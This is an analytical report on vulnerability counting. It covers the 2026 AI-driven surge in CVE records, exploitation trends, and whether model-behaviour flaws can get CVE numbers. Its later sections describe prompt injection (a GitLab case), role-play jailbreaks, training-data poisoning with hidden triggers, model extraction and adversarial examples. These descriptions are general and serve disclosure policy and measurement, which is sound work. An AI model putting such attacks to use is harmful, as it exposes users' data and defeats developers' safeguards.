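There is also a long delay between finding a flaw and publishing a record, because someone has to confirm the finding, contact the developers, wait for a repair and write the record. Garrity notes that Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for searching important software with Mythos, and that only 126 had become published CVE records. Some of the autumn's records may therefore reflect discoveries from the spring. A monthly total depends on how fast people process reports as well as how fast flaws are found. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) notes that declines often mean only that people are ill or on holiday.

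Epoch AI names greater interest in finding bugs as another possible cause, which is hard to separate from the effect of AI tools. If a company reads about Mythos and assigns twenty more engineers to look for flaws, the flaws they find will raise the total even if they use no AI model. The distinction matters little for estimating the stock of flaws, since more people and better tools both raise the fraction of remaining flaws that searchers find in a year.

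The increase was uneven. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* examined the 100 authorities that publish the most records and found that only 24 had measurably sped up their publishing in the previous 18 months. The others held steady or slowed down, apart from a few, such as VulnCheck, that had been speeding up since they began. Growth in the overall total had already sped up in October 2022, well before the current AI tools.

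The rise is concentrated in a quarter of the authorities. This is further evidence against a general decline in software quality, which should have affected most vendors. It fits better with new tools or habits at particular organisations.

However, the finding does not show that AI contributed little. The five largest authorities published 44 per cent of all records in 2024, so 24 authorities could easily produce most of the growth. A small authority that publishes a few records a month would have to publish many more before a statistical test could detect the change. The analysis also seems to predate the steepest part of the rise. Ben Edwards of Empirical Security was already discussing such measurements at the CVE Program's forum on 30 July, when the monthly total was a little over half of October's.

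At that forum, some participants said that the number of reports they received had increased tenfold or more. They also complained of duplicates, ordinary bugs described as vulnerabilities, and polished reports about flaws that did not exist. Outsiders sometimes reported flaws that companies had found themselves months earlier. A minority of participants had noticed no meaningful change. Human reviewers remove many bad reports before publication, but nobody has measured how many get through. Participants described the reviewers as overloaded and exhausted.

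A change in the rules may soon affect the totals again. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial in which leading AI companies could assign CVE numbers to flaws they find in other developers' software. An AI company could do this if the developer is not a numbering authority and nobody else has assigned a number within 72 hours. It would need people to validate its findings and check for duplicates. If the trial clears a backlog like Anthropic's, the total will rise even if the companies find nothing new.

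### Forecasts that did not last the year

FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, forecasts the number of CVE records each year. It forecast 41,000 to 50,000 for 2025, according to BetaNews' *Record-breaking number of vulnerabilities predicted for 2025* (2025), and the actual total was about 48,000. For 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) gives a median forecast of 59,427, with a 90 per cent interval from 30,012 to 117,673. FIRST raised its forecast to about 66,000 in June, and the actual total passed that number in September.

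The February forecast's error by spring depends on which version of the forecast is used. Gamblin compared the 20,293 records he counted up to the end of April with a forecast of 43,757 for the year, which he attributes to FIRST, and found an overshoot of 46 per cent. A total of 43,757 would have been a fall from 2025. Salivio (2026), in *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, repeats the percentage but gives the February median as 59,427. A third of that published median is 19,809, so the count at the end of April was only about 2 per cent above the forecast. On that reading, the forecast was accurate while backfilling was the main source of growth and became inaccurate once the vendors' own finds began to rise.

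A later forecast was also too low. *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report mainly about findings from Google's threat researchers, mentions a late-September projection of 96,000 records for the year. The total passed that figure in November. In the first three weeks of that month, authorities published about 576 records a day. At that pace, the year would end near 124,000, above the top of FIRST's interval.

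*The Evolving CVE Landscape*, by the security research firm Cyentia, forecast that a typical week in 2025 would bring 547 new vulnerability records. The actual average that year was about 920 a week, and in October 2026 it was 548 a day.

These forecasters could only extend past counts. FIRST used historical records and publication trends, and Gamblin's revised model smoothed the daily figures since 2020 and projected them forward. Such models work while search effort grows steadily, but they cannot predict that a company will release a tool that finds hundreds of flaws in a browser within weeks. Empirical Security says its own model, which assumes exponential growth, cannot predict future numbers very well.

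### Exploitation rose more slowly

Three counts of exploited flaws differ, but none rose as fast as the number of vulnerability records. This suggests that software did not become more dangerous at the same rate as the records increased.

By late July, Epoch AI's count of new records for the year was more than 60 per cent above the year before, but Business Standard found no rise in CISA's known-exploited list. Garrity reports that VulnCheck's broader list gained 495 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, 10 per cent more than in the previous six months, while CVE records rose by 45 per cent. The ratio of newly listed exploited flaws to new CVE records fell to 1.4 per cent from a peak of 2.7 per cent in late 2023.

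Google's count rose much more. Greig reports that Google's researchers found 141 vulnerabilities both disclosed and exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average therefore rose by about 67 per cent. Epoch AI's monthly average of new records rose by 79 per cent between the same periods, so by this measure exploitation grew almost as fast as the number of new records.

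VulnCheck and Google disagree partly because their figures cover different periods. VulnCheck's figures stop in June, while Google's include July and August, when the number of records was rising fastest. VulnCheck also compares its figure with the second half of 2025, while Google compares its figure with the whole year.

The lists also cover different flaws. According to *2025 vs. 2024*, by the security vendor Black Kite, CISA added only 245 entries in all of 2025. That is about half as many as VulnCheck added in six months. VulnCheck runs decoy machines with real vulnerabilities and records what attackers do to them. Attackers used 61 of its 495 flaws on these machines, and CISA had listed only 12 of the 61. A third of VulnCheck's entries concern systems for managing websites, many of them WordPress plugins. Garrity links the rise in exploited flaws since 2024 to the WordPress companies'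 numbering, the same artefact that inflates the CVE totals.

Google's narrower definition may matter most. Google apparently counts a flaw only if it is both disclosed and attacked within the period, while VulnCheck counts a flaw when evidence of exploitation appears, however old the flaw is. If attackers become quicker, they will use more of a year's new flaws before the period ends, which will raise Google's count even if they eventually use no more flaws than before. Google's researchers think attackers are using AI to study fixes and turn them into attacks faster. VulnCheck's median time from publication to evidence of exploitation also fell, from 120 days to 80. But in VulnCheck's data, attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, much as in the two previous years, so greater speed may not be the full explanation.

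Exploitation counts also depend on how much effort people put into watching for attacks. Garrity credits 79 sources with each being the first to report at least one exploited flaw. Google tracked 90 flaws that attackers used in 2025 before a fix existed, but notes that its figures cover only detected and disclosed cases and may change as investigators discover past incidents.

Attacks might lag behind disclosures for several reasons. An attacker who already has a reliable way into a network gains little from knowing ten more. Many of the new records also come with a fix, as in the Chrome update. Gamblin expected fewer than 1 per cent of the records GitHub and VulnCheck would publish from May to December to need urgent action, meaning they would be on CISA's list or have an estimated chance of exploitation above 10 per cent.

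So far, attackers have exploited 14 of Garrity's 1,061 AI-found vulnerabilities, or 1.3 per cent, which is about the same as the overall ratio. With only 14 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.2 per cent. A single AI-found vulnerability can still be serious. An AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of disclosure and five more within a week.

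It is too early to say that exploitation will stay low. About 44 per cent of the 2026 records appeared after August, and the figures from VulnCheck and Google don't cover them. Attackers also often take months to use a flaw.

### What a total says about the stock

The number of remaining flaws cannot have quadrupled between October 2025 and October 2026, so nearly all of the rise in new records must have come from changes in how people search for flaws and report them.

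The 2026 total does set a minimum for the number of unrecorded flaws that existed at the end of 2025. Given how long flaws last, most of those found in 2026 must have been in the software by then. Even after a generous deduction for duplicates, backfilling and records that describe no real vulnerability, tens of thousands of unrecorded flaws were in products that people had searched for years. The steady total of about 4,000 a month had not shown that so many remained.

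A yearly total does not put an upper limit on how many vulnerabilities exist, because the same count could come from a large number of vulnerabilities or from a smaller number that people searched for more thoroughly. Researchers could distinguish these cases only by using totals from later years, with search effort held constant.

Search effort will not stay constant, so even a sharp fall in the yearly total would be hard to interpret. In February, FIRST's median forecast for 2027 was 51,018 records, according to ITPro's *CVEs are set to top 50,000 this year, marking a record high* (2026). If the total did drop to that level, it might be because searchers had run out of flaws that current AI tools can find, because GitHub had finished its backfilling, or because reviewers had fallen so far behind that records were waiting in a queue. To tell these causes apart, an analyst would need data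 that the CVE list does not contain, such as the hours or computing power people spent searching and the date they first found each flaw.

Largely the same body of software produced 4,235 records in one October and 17,004 in the next. The same count of AI flaws could therefore look high against the first total and low against the second, which limits what readers can conclude from such a comparison.

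## Which AI flaws may be counted, and when two are the same

Numbering authorities already treat flaws in the code around an AI product's model like any other software flaw. For example, a buffer overflow in TensorFlow, a widely used library for building models, can get a CVE number. People disagree about whether flaws in a model's behaviour should count too, and the total for AI systems could be tiny or enormous depending on whether they do.

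### What the CVE rules allow

The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability does not exclude trained models. It could cover a flaw that lets strangers prompt a chatbot to reveal a customer's passport number. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, judged that a trained model is fairly clearly a product that could be assigned a CVE number. They worked from the programme's 2020 rules, since replaced, which explicitly avoided a strict definition and left most decisions to the numbering authorities. Under those rules, if a product's owner considered something a vulnerability, everyone else had to treat it as one.

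AI companies have some influence over what enters the CVE list, because a vendor that is a numbering authority gets the first chance to handle reports about its own products. OpenAI, for example, has its own process for assigning CVE numbers.

The programme has been trying to define more clearly which AI flaws should get a CVE number. In August 2024 the CVE Board (2024), which oversees the programme, asked for a charter for a working group on AI. That December, a CVE Board member warned that without clear guidelines, outside organisations might decide the scope of AI entries themselves. The working group, which was writing the guidance, then surveyed its members about which cases should qualify, and they disagreed. The minutes of the CVE Board (2025) for 22 January describe the results as "surprisingly mixed".

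By October 2025 the group had a draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. It focused on prompt injection and on programs that run code hidden in a model file when they load it. The group told the CVE Board that most issues arise in the applications that use AI models, not in the models. The Board was still discussing whether to publish the guidance as a white paper or a blog post, and how to distinguish vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits.

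*No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security vendor Zafran, describes one of the group's early conclusions about prompt injection. A case can get a number if the injected text produces a familiar kind of security failure, such as exposing personal data, but generally shouldn't if the text merely gets past a detector.

An entry for GitLab, a service on which programmers store and discuss code, fits this description. According to *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private discussion. The record lists the affected versions of GitLab and the first safe ones (17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2). An administrator can respond by updating GitLab, whichever language model it uses.

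### The case for numbering only the software around the model

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* goes further than the claim that most issues lie in applications, and leaves almost no room for issues that lie in models. NVIDIA describes a model as a file of numbers that other software loads and runs. It says that most CVEs proposed for models actually describe a fault in the surrounding software, tampering with the model or its data before delivery, or a statistical property that such models share, such as memorising parts of their training data.

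NVIDIA compares attacks on models to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker types fragments of a database query into a website to extract secret data one bit at a time. The database answers each query correctly. The fault is in the website, which passes the attacker's text to the database without sanitizing it. By the same reasoning, a model that misreads an altered stop sign is applying its parameters as trained, and the application around it should have detected the attack or limited the damage.

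For any proposed vulnerability number, NVIDIA would ask whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that a number would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA answers no to both questions in almost every case.

The possible exception is deliberate poisoning. An attacker who slips doctored examples into the training data can make an image classifier mislabel every picture that contains a hidden mark. The poisoned model is a particular file of weights that users can identify and replace, so an identifying number might help them. Even then, NVIDIA thinks checking where a model came from is often the better remedy.

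NVIDIA's point about usefulness is persuasive. A record stating that a model is open to jailbreaks wouldn't help users distinguish it from competing models, because they are open to jailbreaks too. The argument that the model is working as trained is weaker. A program with a buffer overflow also carries out its instructions exactly as written, but it still has a vulnerability because the result breaks a protection that its designers intended. A jailbreak likewise breaks a protection that developers intended when they trained the model to refuse certain requests.

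The comparison with databases is also limited, because a website can use the query language's fixed rules to keep a visitor's text separate from its commands. CIRCL's *CWE 1427*, a page on the prompt-injection entry in MITRE's catalogue of types of weakness, notes that a language model often has no way to tell which instructions are malicious. An application can withhold the passport number from the model, but it cannot reliably remove malicious instructions from the text that the model reads. NVIDIA's exception is limited too, because it depends on someone's intentions. It would not cover an equally dependable trigger that a model learned by accident, even though users would be in as much danger.

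Early decisions about which AI flaws got CVE numbers were inconsistent. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) compares attacks on two security products that relied on learned models. An attacker could use the scores from Proofpoint's email filter to build a copy of the model and practise on it, and this flaw got a CVE number. Researchers also found a way past Cylance's malware detector. The CERT response centre published a warning about that flaw, but it got no CVE number. NVIDIA's rule would roughly fit both outcomes, since the remedy for Proofpoint was to reveal less information, which is a change to the application.

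### If flaws in learning algorithms had numbers

The CERT centre had also published a warning about machine learning in general, again without a CVE number. It concerned gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors. According to the warning, attackers can make classifiers trained this way give any wrong answer they choose. Spring and colleagues, who worked at the same institute, imagined giving this flaw a CVE number and considered how each of the six stages of handling a vulnerability would apply to it.

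The discovery of vulnerabilities would change least. Researchers who study attacks on machine-learning systems had published more than 1,900 papers since 2014, and they would immediately count as vulnerability researchers.

The next stage, intake, requires a severity score based on the reasonable worst case. Spring and colleagues found it plausible that someone could attack over a network, automatically, without a password or any action by the user. The worst case for a classifier that helps to steer a car is a crash. The flaw therefore scored 10, the maximum, although it also affects systems in which a wrong answer hardly matters. Spring and colleagues thought this was probably unreasonable and suspected that the scoring system was at fault. People also criticise that system for fitting robots and medical devices badly. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues for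 a standard severity scale because organisations need to set priorities when a type of problem will never be fully solved.

In the analysis stage, security staff need to know whether they run anything with the flaw, but few companies reveal which algorithms their products use, and some would call the information a trade secret. Coordination, which means warning affected vendors privately, would be difficult for the same reason. Private warnings would also puzzle the people who found the flaw, since it had been public for years.

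Two customs would conflict at the disclosure stage. Security researchers usually give a vendor time to prepare a fix before they publish, while machine learning researchers usually publish without warning anyone.

In the last stage, response, organisations typically scan their machines for known software. A scanner that finds version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server can look up its flaws, but no simple scan reveals how a model was trained. Organisations might therefore never find an affected system by using the flaw's number. Or owners might learn that their systems are vulnerable but have no fix to install. Spring and colleagues hoped that some owners would then reconsider whether they needed the system or had protected it well enough.

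They also worked out how many numbers the flaw should get. Under the 2020 rules, if a specification could be implemented securely, each insecure implementation got its own number. If it couldn't, all implementations shared one number. For example, computers round decimals, and careless rounding can cause a vulnerability, but programmers know how to handle rounding safely, so each program that fails to do so gets its own number. Nobody knew a secure way to train a model by gradient descent, so under the rules the flaw should get a single number. There was a precedent for this, since the weakness in MD5, a method for computing a short fingerprint of a file, has its own number.

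Spring and colleagues concluded that the rules, read literally, entitled the warning to a CVE number. But several of them, and several analysts at CERT, would have preferred to list it as a type of weakness, partly because nobody owns gradient descent, so nobody is responsible for fixing it.

A single CVE number for an attack that affects every neural network trained by some form of gradient descent would be almost useless to anyone comparing totals. Developers train nearly all modern neural networks this way, yet the attack would add only one entry to the CVE list, while twenty programmers who each made the same rounding mistake would add twenty.

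### One bad answer or a pattern of them

Cattell and colleagues propose tracking flaws in model behaviour in a separate system, parallel to the CVE system. They define a flaw as unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope that the developers set. This includes bias against a group of people, which usually falls outside the CVE definition because it involves no attack.

They also ask for a different kind of evidence. Everyone expects a learned system to make some mistakes, so a single mistake shows little. For example, a report that a spam filter missed one message is of little use to the filter's makers, and even thousands of missed messages may only lead them to add training examples. A report of an easy way to get any message past the filter would be much more useful.

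Suppose a filter's makers admit that it misses 2 per cent of junk mail. A critic tests it on 100 junk messages and it misses 5. Chance alone would produce 5 or more misses about one time in twenty, so this is weak evidence that the makers are wrong. If it misses 50 out of 1,000, chance is not a believable explanation. Another critic might report that adding one sentence to junk messages gets 90 out of 100 through. That is a serious flaw even if the makers are right about the error rate on ordinary mail.

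Cattell and colleagues accept that some failures are unacceptable even once, and they expect people to decide case by case which failures those are. A critic could collect unrepresentative examples to make a sound model look biased, and a company could dismiss a valid report with statistics that outsiders can't check. Cattell and colleagues give the example of Facebook's models for detecting hate speech and harassment, which work alongside human reviewers under a complicated rulebook. An outsider who sees one wrong decision can seldom tell whether it reveals a flaw or is one of the mistakes the company expects.

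Their proposed remedy begins with the model card, a document that developers publish to describe a model and its uses. The card would state the model's intent and scope in enough detail that reported flaws could be judged against them. The scope would grow to include common uses that the developers had not foreseen. Software would check whether a reported problem can be reproduced, and an independent panel would settle disputes.

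The CVE system does not require this much proof even for ordinary software. CVE Board minutes from 29 October 2025 describe it as "attestation based", meaning it relies on what people report and not on independent tests. Members worried about the growing number of unconfirmed reports and discussed asking for stronger evidence where practical. If Cattell's system were adopted alongside the CVE system, the AI flaws counted would have passed a stricter test than the software flaws.

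### What AI vendors accept

Each company decides which reports to accept. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, the study of vendors' rules for outside researchers, began with 264 companies from the research firm Gartner's lists of AI products. Of these, 36 per cent had no public way to report a vulnerability, 40 per cent offered rewards, and the rest had an unpaid programme or just a contact address. Only 48 companies, or 18 per cent, mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

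The following table shows how often those policies accepted or excluded selected types of report.

| Type of report | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Getting past authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Adversarial example | 4 | 1 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
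| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (a confident false statement) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but companies most readily accept reports that describe a violation of a traditional security goal, whatever part the model played. They are also keen to hear about model extraction, probably because it threatens their own property, although NVIDIA would not call it a flaw in the model. They mostly exclude jailbreaks and false statements, which are among the failures the public most associates with chatbots.

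*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* also records the companies' reasons for excluding reports. Eight wanted a demonstrated effect on security, and seven said the behaviour was expected. Five, including Meta, objected to problems that nobody could reproduce consistently. According to Google's policy, a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. Two companies, including OpenAI, excluded some issues because they could not fix them directly.

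An ordinary software flaw can be included in the CVE list even if it is hard to fix. A count based on these policies would leave out some AI flaws because they are hard to fix, even though those flaws are the most likely to persist.

An exclusion from a reward programme doesn't always mean the company ignores the problem. Google has a separate channel for reports of abuse, and some companies accept AI reports without paying for them. Of the 33 programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same for them as for conventional flaws, 9 paid more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and 4 paid less.

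The policies also keep changing. Between 2018 and 2025, 46 of the companies made 205 AI-related changes, more than half of which altered what researchers could report. The earliest was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product altogether. At least 20 companies made changes in 2024. If a company's count of AI flaws rose that year, that might be because it had begun accepting reports it used to reject.

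### One technique, 200 prompts, five models

Even if everyone agreed that jailbreaks count, they would still have to decide how many there are. Suppose a tester discovers that chatbots will explain how to pick a lock, which their developers trained them to refuse, if she asks for the explanation as a scene in a play. She writes 200 versions of the request, with different characters and settings, and every one works on five models from five companies. She could report any of these totals:

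| What she counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Techniques | 1 |
| Models that the technique defeats | 5 |
| Prompts that work | 200 |
| Pairs of a prompt and a model | 1,000 |

The smallest total for the chatbots is 1 flaw and the largest is 1,000, so a browser with 250 CVE records would have either 250 times as many flaws as the chatbots or a quarter as many.

The CVE rule on separately fixable flaws is meant to settle such questions. Each company can retrain its own model without affecting the others, which suggests at least five flaws. But if all five companies adapted the same published model, their chatbots would resemble five products that include one faulty library, which share a single CVE number. And if nobody knows how to train a model that resists the technique, the reasoning that Spring and colleagues applied to gradient descent also leads to a count of one.

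The 200 prompts are harder to count. A company could add a filter that blocks the exact wording of prompt 17 but leaves prompt 18 working. If that counts as a fix, each model has 200 flaws, and the tester can create another by renaming a character. Most engineers would say the filter hides the problem without fixing it. A real fix would change how the model responds to the whole technique, but nobody can be sure in advance which prompts retraining will stop.

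Suppose the company tries two kinds of retraining on separate copies of its model. One stops prompts 1 to 140, and the other stops prompts 61 to 200. If these are the only available fixes, the rule gives the following answers:

- Prompts 1 and 200 are two flaws, because each kind of retraining stops one and leaves the other.
- Prompts 1 and 100 are one flaw, because no available fix stops prompt 1 without also stopping prompt 100.
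- Prompts 100 and 200 are one flaw, because no available fix stops prompt 200 without also stopping prompt 100.

So prompts 1 and 100 expose the same flaw, as do prompts 100 and 200, but prompts 1 and 200 expose different flaws. No way of sorting the prompts into flaws agrees with all three answers. The answers could also change if the company invents a third kind of retraining. Fixes can overlap in ordinary software too, but there an analyst can usually settle whether two flaws are the same by pointing to the faulty lines of code.

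In doubtful cases, the programme's defaults merge issues but count products separately. Under these defaults, the 200 prompts count as one flaw in each of the five models, for a total of 5. This is workable, and a numbering authority could apply it consistently. But the defaults are a convention for cases where no one knows whether the issues are distinct, and the total would still be 5 if the tester found 20,000 more prompts.

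### Random answers, silent updates and missing specifications

The example assumed that each prompt always works, but a language model's answers are partly random. If each of the 200 prompts has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding on a given model, a tester who tries each one once will find about 10 that work. With 20 attempts each, she will find about 128, and with 100 attempts, about 199. Her count depends mostly on how many times she tries each prompt. Conventional software has intermittent flaws too, such as two operations that interfere only when they happen at almost the same moment. But once an engineer has found the cause, the flaw counts as one, however rarely it appears.

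Companies that run models on their own servers can also change them without telling anyone. Cattell and colleagues point out that users often can't see which version they are using, and that outsiders can't reproduce a flaw once it has been fixed. A tester who finds 30 working prompts in March and 30 different ones in June may have tested two different models. Other online software has the same problem, and CVE entries for it used to be rare. By the end of 2024, Microsoft and Google had both adopted policies of issuing CVE numbers for cloud service flaws that customers don't need to act on, so the CVE programme can cover products that users never install. An entry for such a product still depends on the company disclosing the change.

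Whether a behaviour is a flaw depends on what the system should do, and nobody has fully specified that for a general-purpose chatbot. Spring and colleagues suggest that for a classifier, an acceptable error rate could serve as the security policy. An attacker who makes normally rare errors common would then violate it. They add that security analysts find policies about probabilities hard to reason about. Much ordinary software also lacks a complete specification, and its security policy can change with its surroundings. They note that stickers on stop signs were not a vulnerability of learned systems before self-driving cars existed. Still, almost any policy forbids a stranger from running commands on someone else's computer, so people can agree on many software flaws without a specification, while few chatbot failures are as clear-cut.

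Finally, one flaw may affect the products of many developers, as is common in conventional software, where companies share libraries and follow the same standards. In these cases the rules assign the number to the shared library or standard, which usually has an owner who can correct it. But when one adversarial example causes errors in several models that share no code, the common cause is in the data or the training method, and there may be no shared component to number and nobody to send the report to.

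## How many database entries concern AI systems

Analysts have to identify for themselves which CVE records concern AI, and their totals for the same year differ widely. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues for the security company Trend Micro, counted 2,130 for 2025. Cisco's security research arm, Talos, counted 330. Both started from about 48,200 records, so AI accounts for 4.4 per cent of the year's records by Trend Micro's count and 0.7 per cent by Talos's. Trend Micro's count rose by 34.6 per cent from 2024, while Talos's rose by 96 per cent.

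### What each search picks up

Talos searched the records for 24 terms. Most are product and company names, such as TensorFlow, Ollama and ChatGPT. The other three are "prompt injection", "large language model" and "Model Context Protocol" (MCP, a standard for connecting models to other software).

A search like this misses any product that is not on the list. Talos did not search for Langflow or Flowise, two popular tools for building AI applications. *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story headlines are scarier than reality*, a blog post from the security vendor Expel, tracks 121 CVE records for Langflow and 96 for Flowise. The search can also pick up flaws that have little to do with AI, such as an ordinary cross-site scripting flaw in a WordPress plugin that sends text to ChatGPT, because the record contains the word "ChatGPT". The list probably exaggerates growth as well, because Talos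 drew it up after the end of 2025 and included names that had only recently become prominent. "Claude" and MCP, for example, did not appear in the 2024 records.

Girnus and colleagues filtered records by keyword, then used a language model to check each remaining record and sort it into one or more of eight categories. They identified 6,086 AI-related records from 2018 to 2025, including 3,127 in the category for graphics processors and AI hardware. That category includes Nvidia's drivers, the software a computer uses to control its graphics processor. AI developers depend on these drivers, but so do people who play games, and a memory error in a driver can endanger a computer that has never run an AI model.

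The total therefore depends heavily on what counts as AI hardware. Girnus and colleagues forecast 1,000 to 1,300 hardware records for 2026, which they describe as a rise of 10 to 43 per cent. That implies about 909 in 2025. Without those hardware records, their 2025 total would be about 1,220, still almost four times Talos's.

The description of the method gives no error rate, and even a small one would matter. If the filter and the model together wrongly accepted 1 per cent of the roughly 46,000 unrelated records in 2025, about 460 of the 2,130 accepted records would be mistakes. The report's count for MCP servers suggests at least one error. It lists 102 records, of which 95 are from 2025 and none from 2024. That leaves seven from before 2024, but Anthropic did not release MCP until November 2024.

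Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025), another vendor's blog post, uses a very narrow definition. It finds four AI vulnerabilities in 2024 and thirteen in 2025 up to the time of writing. The security company Wallarm counted more than 400 for 2024, and Fluency criticises it for including almost any flaw in the interfaces between programs. But one of Fluency's thirteen is a crash in ASUS AI Suite 3, a utility for tuning ASUS motherboards, which Fluency seems to have included because the product has "AI" in its name.

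Fluency lists four flaws from 2024 and thirteen from 2025, but the number grew because Fluency changed what it counted. All four flaws from 2024 are prompt injections, while only three from 2025 are. Most of the other ten are conventional faults, such as loading files unsafely. Fluency left conventional faults out of its 2024 list, although AI tools had them that year too. Expel, for example, lists one in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer.

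| Who counted | What they included | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girnus and colleagues | Anything a filter and a language model judged AI-related, including graphics drivers | 1,583 | 2,130 |
| Wallarm | AI products and, according to Fluency, most flaws in nearby interfaces | over 400 | – |
| Cisco Talos | Records containing any of 24 terms | 168 | 330 |
| Fluency Security | AI frameworks and their direct uses | 4 | 13 (part of the year) |

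The largest count for 2024 is about 400 times the smallest. Black Kite's *The AI Factor* counts 389 AI-related vulnerabilities that affect companies through their suppliers. That total is close to Talos's figure for 2025, but the two figures measure different things.

### Mostly flaws in the surrounding code

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, tried to separate conventional flaws in AI software from attacks on learned behaviour. He built a system of AI agents in which one proposes a label for each record and another criticises it. He ran it on about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025, with these results:

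- 98.4 per cent did not concern AI.
- 1.05 per cent, or about 1,340 records, were traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, meaning the software and other components from which people build AI products.
- 0.52 per cent, or about 670 records, were "adversarial AI", such as prompt injection.

About two thirds of the AI-related records were conventional flaws. Maugeri's abstract gives no error rate, and the adversarial share is so small that labelling errors could distort it badly. If the agents mislabelled one in every 400 unrelated records as adversarial, about 315 of the 670 records with that label, almost half, would be false. The adversarial label is also broader than "model-behaviour flaw", because a prompt injection often succeeds partly through mistakes in the application.

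The types of flaw in the Trend Micro data look conventional too. Only 664 of the 6,086 records had a type, and the most common were cross-site scripting (62), code injection (45) and unsafe loading of stored data (38). MITRE's catalogue has an entry for prompt injection, but that type is not among the ten most common in the data, so at most 19 of the 664 records can have it. The number of prompt injections may be higher, because analysts can classify a prompt injection by the attack it leads to. For example, Fluency lists a flaw in LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications, in which a prompt injection led to a database attack.

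Even Girnus and colleagues' "AI model security" category, with 876 records, covers the programs that serve, run and check models. Expel attributes 50 CVE records to Anthropic's Claude and says the exposure is entirely in the tools Claude acts through, such as its coding assistant.

A typical case is a flaw in Open WebUI, a program that lets a group of people chat with a language model. Kaspersky's *Exploits and vulnerabilities in Q2 2026* explains that before letting a user pin a message in a channel, the program checked whether the user could read the channel but not whether they could change anything. Someone with read-only access could therefore change which messages everyone saw first. The mistake would be the same in a chat program with no AI, and developers can correct it by adding the missing check.

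### The jump in 2021

Girnus and colleagues count 178 AI-related records for 2018, 201 for 2019, 194 for 2020 and 539 for 2021. They call the 2021 spike artificial and attribute it to Google's systematic search for flaws in its TensorFlow library.

*On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has figures that can test this explanation. It reports 34 TensorFlow vulnerabilities in 2020, 243 in 2021 and 407 by 10 January 2023. The 407 must be a running total, because the paper reports only 443 CVE records for TensorFlow and four other frameworks combined. The 34 and 243 could be yearly counts or running totals. If they are yearly counts, the number of new TensorFlow records per year rose by 209 from 2020 to 2021. If they are running totals, there were 209 new records in 2021 and at most 34 in 2020, so the rise was at least 175.

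The total number of AI-related records rose by 345. TensorFlow accounts for between 51 and 61 per cent of that rise, assuming that Girnus and colleagues captured all the TensorFlow records. The audit was probably the largest single cause. But AI-related records outside TensorFlow also rose by at least 70 per cent, and the total did not fall back in 2022, when it reached 569.

TensorFlow was also the only one of the five frameworks to publish its own security advisories. The other four (PyTorch, OpenCV, Keras and Caffe) had 36 CVE records between them. Lai and colleagues searched the projects' code changes for signs of security fixes, checked the results by hand, and found 895 vulnerabilities in those four. Their search terms included "crash" and "overflow", so a CVE numbering authority might reject many of the 895. Still, the 36 records reflect reporting habits more than code quality.

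Increased searching for flaws in AI tools may also have contributed to the rise from 692 records in 2023 to 1,583 in 2024. *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories* (Ayala and Garcia, 2025) describes how huntr, a platform that pays people who find flaws in open-source software, changed hands in mid-2023. It became a programme specifically for AI projects and raised its rewards. Anyone who depended on those payments then had a reason to switch from examining other software to examining AI tools.

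Girnus and colleagues argue that growth from 2024 to 2025 was structural and not the result of another audit. Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, added a category for AI infrastructure in 2025, and they expect it to produce more findings, as new categories have done before. If so, part of the next rise will also be due to people's choice of where to look for vulnerabilities.

### What never reaches the list

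Developers discuss far more security problems in AI software than the CVE list contains. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) collected 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face, a site where people share trained models, and from related projects on GitHub. Only about 1 per cent contained an explicit term such as "vulnerability" or "CVE", so the researchers trained a small language model on 723 hand-labelled examples to find security discussions that lacked such terms. This brought the number of security discussions to 312,868, of which 320, about one in a thousand, had a link to a CVE number.

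This does not mean that 999 in every thousand AI vulnerabilities lack a CVE number. Nguyen and colleagues checked a sample of the discussions and found that 13.3 per cent did not concern security. They also defined security broadly enough to include accidental failures. More than a third of the discussions they analysed in detail were about incompatible files or software, such as a program that crashed on a file type it did not recognise. Several discussions may also concern the same event. After attackers hid cryptocurrency miners in Ultralytics, a computer vision package, people in several projects that used it started their own threads. And a discussion may concern a flaw that has a CVE number without mentioning the number.

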